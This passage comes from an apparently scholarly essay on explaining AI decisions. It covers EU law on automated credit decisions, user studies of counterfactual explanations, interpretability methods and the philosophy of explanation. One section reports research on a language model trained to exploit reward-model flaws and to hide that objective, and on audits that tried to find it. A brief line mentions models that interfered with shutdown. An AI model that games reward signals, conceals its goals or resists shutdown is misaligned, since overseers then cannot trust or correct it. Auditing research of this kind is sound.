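In the European Union, an applicant who asks why an automated system refused her has some legal rights to an answer. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Lawyers had disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

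The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that cost 10 euros a month. An automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked an expert what the firm ought to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it disclosed.

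The Court of Justice held that an applicant has a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. So a bank that handed over all the parameters of its neural network would not have explained its decision in the legal sense.

For credit scores, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This resembles the nearest-input explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but a single one might not be enough, because "how far" seems to require describing how the result varies. The explanation also has to match what the company actually did, so a counterfactual from a simplified copy of its program would presumably fail if the copy and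 the program gave the applicant different results.

Zednik had expected the GDPR to give applicants the factors behind a decision but no information about how the program calculates it. The Court went somewhat further by including the procedure. It also dealt with two problems that counterfactual explanations leave open. Another part of Article 15 lets applicants check that their data are correct, which would help someone whose file wrongly records a missed payment. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court found that EU law does not allow Austria's general rule denying access in such cases.

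Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision and the part an AI system played in it, if the decision was based on the output of certain high-risk systems and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's provision, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help when a loan officer makes the final decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). In Yao's terms, an explanation of the system's part in the decision is closer to a role explanation than to a diagnostic one. For example, the applicant could learn that the officer always follows the score, which no analysis of the program would reveal.

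It is less clear when she can use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that the EU amended it and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by the law firm Steptoe. So Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so applicants may find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

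### Explanations people like and explanations that help

An ordinary user may want an explanation to help predict what a system will do next. Researchers often ask people how satisfying they find an explanation, which is easier to measure than whether it helps them predict the system, but the two may differ.

In 2022, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne compared counterfactual and causal explanations in a study of 127 volunteers, using a simple program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Some volunteers received counterfactual explanations, such as "with three drinks, this person would have been under the limit". Others received causal explanations, such as "five drinks put this person over the limit", and the rest received only a description. Volunteers given counterfactuals predicted the program's decisions better than those given descriptions, but no better than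 those given causal explanations. However, they were more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than volunteers given causal ones.

Celar and Byrne found much the same in 2023. Participants considered counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the program's decisions equally well with either. Counterfactuals helped more when participants had to make the decisions themselves. So even with the same program and users, the advantage of counterfactuals depends on whether the task is to predict the program's decision or to make one's own.

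These programs followed simple rules. People might think differently about a self-driving car, which they could easily treat as having goals. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) investigated this by showing 54 people short animations of traffic, such as a car turning right and stopping for pedestrians. They asked each participant to explain the car's actions in terms of its goal, say what had influenced it, and describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of these answers for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were.

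Raters preferred the answers about goals and influences to the counterfactual ones, by small but statistically clear margins. The best predictor of a high rating was how strongly the raters thought an answer referred to the car's goals or intentions, whichever instruction had produced it. One answer, that the car had acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5. The ratings did not depend on whether the first group had been explaining the behaviour of a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

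The result is weaker evidence against counterfactuals than it looks, because of how the researchers worded the instructions. For the other two kinds of explanation, they asked participants to "explain" what the car had done, but for counterfactuals they asked for changes to the scene and added that the new actions need not be sensible. One participant wrote that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the people who were walking, an answer that scored 2.13. It follows the instruction but hardly explains why the car stopped. Gyevnar and colleagues mention a counterfactual that would have done better, that the car would have run over the pedestrians if it had not stopped, which also conveys the car's purpose. Participants often mixed the kinds, and raters found at least two in 73 per cent of the answers.

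Nobody in this study had to predict what the car would do next. The explanations came from onlookers who had no access to any vehicle's software, so people can evidently be satisfied by an explanation that no one has checked against the system. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had tested several methods for explaining classifiers and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate a model's behaviour. If a company chooses explanations by customer satisfaction, its passengers could therefore misjudge what a car will do even though they feel they understand it.

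### Four teams look for a hidden objective

An auditor has the opposite problem to the passenger's, because the system may have a goal that nobody would guess from its ordinary behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have such a goal and challenged others to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. Afterwards it also exploited flaws it knew only from the documents. The simplest description of its behaviour was that it aimed to do whatever reward models score highly, even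 when users would not want it. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this goal.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

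The auditors were looking for a goal, so their purpose determined the kind of answer. But the evidence for the goal came from the network's features, behaviour and history. Comparing the teams doesn't show which of these mattered most, because the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data. Marks and colleagues later tried eight techniques separately, but by then the investigators knew what they were looking for, which makes a clue much easier to recognise.

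Later work has been less favourable to tools that examine a model's internals. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Researchers have since reproduced the model with publicly available weights. In 2026 a larger test called AuditBench covered 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its investigating agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, particularly ones that used another language model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that examined internals could help, but some that worked well in isolation did not make the agent more successful.

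In AuditBench, hidden behaviour was also easier to find when researchers had instilled it by training on documents rather than on examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues relied heavily on documents, so their three successful teams may have had a relatively easy case. None of these studies can show whether the results extend to a goal that a model acquired without anyone intending it, because researchers planted every behaviour.

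### When a simple probe does better

Zednik assigns how-questions to engineers, and the features that sparse autoencoders find seem well suited to answering them. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these features on a practical task, recognising harmful requests from a model's activations. The team hoped the features would work better than simpler methods on unfamiliar requests, including prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

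The simpler method was a linear probe, which calculates one score from all the activations *a* at some point in the network:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

The probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. The rival method used the strengths *z* of a few features from a sparse autoencoder:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b*

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single sparse autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of around 20 features could handle requests like those in the training examples, but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. One possible reason is that an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features may lack information that the probe can use. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

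One task is a narrow basis for such a decision, but other researchers were finding similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including under conditions where features might be expected to help, such as few or mislabelled examples. Features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

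These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because someone has already decided what to look for and labelled the examples. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden in a model can't train a probe for it, and may learn more from a list of features, some of them unexpected. The comparisons also don't show that a probe explains anything, since it may rely on information the model doesn't use. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs a filter, since a good detector is enough for that. She would need an explanation if she wanted to know whether the filter will still work after the next round of training.

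In December 2025 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Reverse-engineering whole networks was no longer their main aim. They would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with a clear result, and try the simplest method first. The earlier investigation of models that interfered with a shutdown fits this approach, because it relied on reading the models' reasoning and rewriting the prompt. The risk is that measurable tasks favour quick methods over research that might take years to produce useful results, such as work on how a network computes.

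### Do explanations change what people do?

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues complain more broadly that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" and that people often discard them after producing them. In their view, the field has invented methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They exempt research on networks' internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

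One study used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The study found that 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should accomplish, and only 11 per cent included a study with users. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22.

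They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether the explanation was faithful or assumed it was. Even so, 44 per cent said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 32 per cent said moderately.

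Those answers seem to conflict with the claim that explanations rarely change anything. The researchers reply that the benefits are often informal and hard to reproduce. The answers may also be unreliable, because people who say an explanation helped them may be like volunteers who rate an explanation highly without predicting any better. The survey did not compare projects that used explanations with similar ones that did not, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

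The study's small sample also sought explanations mostly for technical reasons, such as finding patterns in data or debugging. Only three of the 34 mentioned complying with regulations, although in the EU a company may now have to defend its explanation in court.

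## When do two explanations of the same behaviour compete?

A regulator and an engineer may need different explanations of the same refused loan. Those explanations can contradict each other, and either can be false even if it suits its user's purpose. So before we call two explanations of a model's behaviour complementary, we need to know what would make them compete. Philosophers' answers depend partly on how many kinds of explanation they recognise.

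### One kind of explanation or many

According to mechanistic monism, only a description of a mechanism really explains. This view draws on Carl Craver's distinction, set out in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), between explanatory models and "phenomenal" ones that only relate inputs to outputs. By this standard, McCoy and colleagues did not explain GPT-4's errors, since they named none of its parts. Kaplan and Craver set this standard for models in neuroscience, not for every science. It may be too strict even there, because it seems to demand a fairly direct match between the parts of the model and the parts of the brain.

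The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger defends a broader monism. He thinks every explanation gives information about counterfactual dependence, meaning how the thing being explained would have differed if something else had been different. This covers causal and mechanistic explanations, and also those that seem to cite no cause. In an example by Marc Lange, a mother can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among five children because 23 is not a multiple of five. Similarly, suppose a network has to repeat any one of 300 words, but passes each word through a single number that can take only 256 values. At least two words must share a value, so the network can't repeat both correctly, however long it trains. With 512 possible values, each word could have its own.

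Rice and Rohwer (2021), in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, reject every such monism. They treat explanation as a cluster concept, as Wittgenstein treated games. Games resemble one another in many overlapping ways, but no feature is common to them all. Rice and Rohwer collected the features that seven well-known accounts of explanation emphasise. Four of the features and five of the accounts compare as follows:

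| Account | Cites causes | Shows what depends on what | Must be true | Makes the result expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivation from laws | | | yes | yes |
| Causal | yes | yes | yes | |
| Mechanistic | yes | yes | yes | |
| Equilibrium | | yes | | yes |
| Mathematical | | yes | yes | |

They argue that an explanation can lack any one of these features. We can explain a run of 100 heads by the properties of a fair coin, even though the run was extremely improbable. Physicists explain how matter changes phase by assuming, falsely, that it contains infinitely many particles.

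Rice and Rohwer's lists make counterfactual dependence look like the best candidate for a common feature. Only two of the seven accounts leave it out, and Rice and Rohwer accept that neither of those may be sufficient by itself. Their case against it therefore rests mainly on an example in which Julie and Michael both throw rocks at a window, and Julie's arrives first and breaks it. A teacher who wants to know whom to blame can explain the damage by Julie's throw, even though Michael's rock would have broken the window without her. Rice and Rohwer add that holding Michael's behaviour fixed doesn't restore the dependence, since he did throw.

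But we can hold fixed the fact that Michael's rock never struck the glass, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl did in analysing a similar case. If Julie had not thrown, and Michael's rock had still not struck the glass, the window would be intact. Researchers can use the same method to isolate what the name movers in GPT-2 small contribute, by holding the backup heads at their normal values. Rice and Rohwer could answer that the teacher needn't know any of this to explain who broke the window. That is true, but it shows only that people can explain without mentioning a dependence, not that no dependence exists.

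Other pluralists focus more on how to use several explanations at once. Schemes that match explanations to stakeholders choose the one that suits each person's purpose. The integrative pluralism of Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, also requires combining explanations. Mitchell studied explanations of how social insects divide up their work. Some models describe natural selection, others genetic differences, and others simple rules that each insect follows. Each model isolates a few causes, so the models need not contradict one another, but biologists have to combine them to explain what happens in an actual colony.

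Eric Hochstein goes further and argues that only a collection of models can explain a complex phenomenon, because no single model does everything people want from an explanation. Rice and Rohwer object that science would then have explained much less than scientists believe. Hochstein's view also seems too strict when applied to Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code. They did not find a mechanism, but a developer can learn from their controls why one dataset was harmful and a nearly identical one was not.

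### Sorting explanations of AI systems

Williams and colleagues recommend Mitchell's pluralism to interpretability researchers and deny that studying a model's behaviour is an inferior alternative to studying its mechanisms. Behavioural experiments show researchers what needs explaining, and a characteristic error can suggest that the model uses a particular algorithm. Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan similarly argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) that prompting experiments and research on a model's internals complement each other. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends tools from cognitive science for each of Marr's three levels.

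A finer classification comes from Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. It sorts explanations by what they explain and by what they use to explain it. Machine learning offers five candidates for either role:

- *S*, the part of the world that the data describe
- *D*, the data
- *F*, the function from inputs to outputs that training arrives at
- *M*, the model that computes the function
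- *O*, the optimisation procedure that trained the model

*M* → *ŷ* means that the trained model *M* explains a single output *ŷ*, and {*M*, *O*} → *F* means that the model and its training *O* together explain the whole function *F*. Räz uses this notation to point out that, contrary to a common assumption, someone affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant, may need facts about *M* and *O* to understand her result even if she has no interest in understanding *M* for its own sake.

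*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies these axes to research on grokking and on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Explanations of the networks that add on a circle can differ widely on such axes. Nanda and colleagues' formula describes what happens inside one trained network during a single calculation. Their account of weight decay covers thousands of passes through the training data. The claim that networks need more frequencies for a larger modulus is about a whole class of networks.

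Such schemes help show when people are answering different questions, but the answers may still be inconsistent. Suppose someone explains grokking by saying that the network discovers the circular procedure at the moment its accuracy jumps. This describes training, whereas the five frequencies help describe the mechanism. Yet this explanation implies that the frequencies would do nothing useful if we isolated them shortly before the jump. Nanda and colleagues' measurements contradict this, because the circular procedure had already been growing for a long time by then.

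### If the activations do all the work

Some philosophers have thought that explanations at different levels exclude each other even when they predict the same result for every experiment. In the 1980s, Jaegwon Kim argued that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. He later made a related argument about mental causes. If the state of someone's brain is enough to make her raise her arm, her wish to raise it seems to play no part in causing the movement.

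The same reasoning applies to a feature in a network, such as a prompt's being in French:

1. The activations at a given layer, together with the weights, are enough to fix the output.
2. The network can't stop representing the feature unless some activations change.
3. The feature is not identical to any one pattern of activations, because many patterns carry it.
4. An effect doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in cases like that of a victim whom two bullets hit at once.
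5. The feature and the pattern are not like two bullets, because the feature is present only by virtue of the pattern.

Therefore the pattern causes the output and the feature does not.

Step 1 is more secure for networks than for brains, since anyone with the weights can calculate the output. If the argument is sound, it threatens functional analyses and explanations by beliefs or goals as well as explanations by features, because they all cite states that many different patterns could realise. Kim responded by identifying such a state, on each occasion, with whatever realises it. But "the model recognised French" would then name a different cause on almost every run.

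The usual reply is that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Stephen Yablo used the bird that pecks at anything red to argue that a cause should include enough to bring about the effect, but nothing that makes no difference to it. James Woodward defended a version of the idea, and so did Christian List and Peter Menzies. In a simplified form of List and Menzies' account, *X* makes the difference to *Y* if

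*Y* occurs when *X* does, and *Y* would not occur if *X* did not.

An invented example has a layer of two units, *u* and *v*, whose activations are whole numbers from 0 to 3. French prompts make *u* + *v* at least 4, and the topic of the prompt affects how the total divides between the units. English prompts keep the total below 4. The next layer makes the model answer in French whenever the total is at least 4, and in English otherwise. Six of the 16 possible patterns carry the feature:

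(1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3)

Suppose a French prompt about cooking produces the pattern (3, 1), and the model answers in French. The pattern is enough for a French answer, but without it the answer might still have been in French, because a French prompt about football might have produced (1, 3) and got a French answer too. The feature is also enough for a French answer, and without it the answer would have been in English, because all six patterns that carry it lead to French and all ten others lead to English. The feature, rather than the exact pattern, therefore made the difference to the language of the answer.

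Researchers can test this claim by replacing the activations with those from a French prompt about football, which should leave the language unchanged, and then with those from an English prompt about cooking, which should change it.

The result could also have favoured a more detailed description. Suppose the next layer leads to French only if *u* is also 3. Then (3, 1) still leads to French, but (1, 3) doesn't, and French prompts about football get English answers. "The prompt was in French" is no longer enough, so a correct explanation has to mention *u*. List and Menzies concluded that a cause at one level sometimes excludes a cause at another, and that the excluded cause can be at either the higher or the lower level.

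Kim could object that this changes the subject. He thought of a cause as something that produces its effect, and on that view the individual activations produce the output, whichever description is more useful. Michael Baumgartner pointed out a further difficulty with Woodward's theory. Nobody can change a feature without changing the units that carry it, and those units affect the output. So an intervention on the feature seems to break the rule that it may affect the output only through the feature. Woodward later amended the rule so that the units carrying a feature do not count as a separate route to the output. The amendment seems reasonable for networks, because without it hardly anything larger than a single activation could be a cause.

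But proportionality alone is too easy to satisfy. In any network, "being in a state that leads to a French answer" is perfectly proportional to a French answer, yet explains nothing. The example avoids this problem because the language of the prompts determines which patterns belong together before anyone looks at the answers. Without such a restriction, Sutter and colleagues found their chosen algorithm in untrained networks using non-linear maps.

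### A criterion for competition

The exact pattern still explains why the total was 4 and not 5, and so perhaps why the model was only just confident enough to answer in French. Christopher Pincock thinks, more generally, that different kinds of explanation answer different contrastive questions, so no single fact has several unrelated explanations. Rice and Rohwer agree that contrasts matter, but they allow that the same phenomenon often has several sufficient explanations, none better than the others.

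Both positions are compatible with a criterion that uses the explanandum, the contrast and Woodward's interventions. Two explanations compete when

- they have the same explanandum,
- they have the same contrast, and
- they imply different results for the same intervention.

Räz would object that some requests for explanation have no contrast. Someone who asks why she got a certain prediction may only want to know how the program works. If the program is simple, a full description of it is a complete answer. The criterion can cover this case if we treat the description as an answer to every contrast it settles.

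Two explanations of the loan program's decision count as complementary because they don't disagree about any intervention. One is that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant's income had been 60 instead of 40. The other is the program's formula, which requires the weighted sum of income, savings and missed payments to reach 2.0. Both explain why the bank refused her application instead of approving it. If we change her income to 60 in the file, both imply approval. If we change it to 50, the formula gives 1.6 and a refusal, while the counterfactual implies nothing either way. Räz points out that a full account of the function entails every counterfactual of this kind, so separate counterfactuals are useful mainly when the function is too complicated to grasp.

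The two accounts of the backup heads in GPT-2 small conflict. Both concern why these heads support the correct name more strongly when researchers remove the signal from the name movers than when they leave it alone. Suppose a head's contribution is −0.2 with the full signal and 0.2 without it:

| Strength of the signal | Contribution if the head idles until the signal fails | Contribution if it opposes the signal throughout |
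| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An experimenter can distinguish the two accounts by halving the signal, but not by removing it completely. The numbers here are invented, but Ahmad and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, and most of the heads they could test fitted the second account. The explanations were already competing before anyone ran the experiment, because they implied different results.

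Two explanations can name different mechanisms without competing, because several groups of mechanisms may each be enough for a model's task without any of them being necessary. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, where each new panel reads the earlier panels' notes and adds its own. Some jurors reason well and others rely on superficial cues, and if one group were absent, others would do its work.

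For two pathways, A and B, removal experiments would have these results:

| What is true of the model | Answer without A | Answer without B | Answer without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It needs A only | wrong | right | wrong |
| It needs B only | right | wrong | wrong |
| Either is enough | right | right | wrong |
| It needs both | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| It needs neither | right | right | right |

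If either of two pathways, A and B, is enough to produce a network's answer, one team may report that A can produce it and another that B can, and both will be correct. Their explanations compete only if one team adds that the other pathway does nothing. So some of the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for a single XOR network might be true together, if the network computes its answer in more than one way at once.

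The table doesn't show whether B is always active or takes over only when A fails, because the results would be the same in both cases. To find out, researchers would have to remove A while keeping B as it was in the normal run, just as we held fixed that Michael's rock did not strike the glass. If the answer is then wrong, B was only a backup in the normal run.

Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish whether a model contains a sound procedure from whether that procedure controls the output. One researcher might find correct reasoning about a disease inside a medical model, while another finds that the model answered from a superficial cue. Both could be right, because the sound procedure may be present but too weak to determine the diagnosis. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the diagnosis needs to know whether the sound procedure or the cue produced it.

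### Does pluralism let any story count?

If purposes and contrasts determine which explanation is appropriate, any story may seem acceptable as long as somebody finds it useful. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection to van Fraassen in 1987. Because van Fraassen had placed no limit on the relevance relation, a questioner could choose astrological influence, and the positions of the planets would then explain why President Kennedy died on the day he did. A bank could similarly tell an applicant that it refused her because of her star sign.

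Räz answers by separating the choice of question from the truth of the answer. An applicant's interests may lead her to ask for the closest inputs that would have got a different result, but those inputs depend only on the program and the measure of distance. He also requires an explanation to be both graspable and grounded in facts. These requirements conflict, because simplifying usually introduces some falsehood.

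We therefore can't require explanations to be completely true. For example, mathematicians have proved that training certain linear networks with one hidden layer doesn't get stuck at a poor solution. Räz treats this as a how-possibly explanation of why training also works for deep, non-linear networks, since nobody knows how far the reasons in the proof apply to them. He asks that people at least label such idealisations, and warns that later authors tend to drop the labels when they repeat the result.

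We can still rule explanations out in several ways, one of which is to test their faithfulness. If we change the applicant's date of birth so that only her star sign is different, and her score stays the same, her star sign did not cause the refusal. Similarly, Claude's claim to have carried the 1 fails as an account of its addition because nothing in the graph corresponded to that step.

We can also require an explanation to make predictions about new cases. Wang and colleagues met this requirement when they used their circuit to predict a kind of mistake that GPT-2 small then made. An explanation that attributes behaviour to a villain persona does not meet it if people revise the persona after every experiment.

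Explanations at different levels also have to be consistent with each other. If Betley and colleagues are right about implied intent and the OpenAI team is right about a toxic persona feature, the feature should have risen less in the model trained on classroom requests than in the one trained on ordinary requests. If it had risen equally in both while only one misbehaved, the feature alone could not explain the difference.

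None of these tests depends on what the listener finds satisfying. But they don't exclude every bad explanation, and the cluster concept may not either. Rice and Rohwer say that deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow satisfies none of their lists of sufficient features, but this is less clear than they suggest. Deriving an applicant's income from her score uses arithmetic and true premises, and we could add that her income would have been higher if her score had been. These look like the three features on their list for mathematical explanations. To exclude the derivation, they would have to say that it cites the wrong sort of dependence, since changing the score would not change her income.

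We excluded the star sign and the derived income by asking what would happen if something changed, and we compared the two fine-tuned models in the same way. A monist can argue that if every explanation has to pass tests like these, perhaps every explanation is information about what depends on what, as Reutlinger holds. Pincock argues that pluralists face a dilemma. If explanations have nothing in common, there seems to be no reason to call them all explanations, but if they share something important, they may be a single kind after all.

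Rice and Rohwer reply that common features are easy to find. All explanations answer questions and contain some truth, but a scientist can't learn from this how to explain anything, and they consider "involves a dependence" almost as uninformative. They underrate the dependence requirement, which was strong enough to exclude the star sign. A pluralist would do better to reply that passing the same test doesn't prove that two explanations are of the same kind. Doctors use blood tests to detect both diabetes and anaemia, which are different diseases. The monist will answer that a blood test only detects a disease, whereas an intervention directly tests an explanation's claim.

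This dispute has fewer consequences than the one with mechanistic monism. Reutlinger can accept all four kinds of explanation, provided that each conveys a real dependence, so he and a pluralist could agree about every explanation in this section and still disagree about how to classify them. A mechanistic monist, by contrast, would have to say that McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted GPT-4's errors without explaining any of them.
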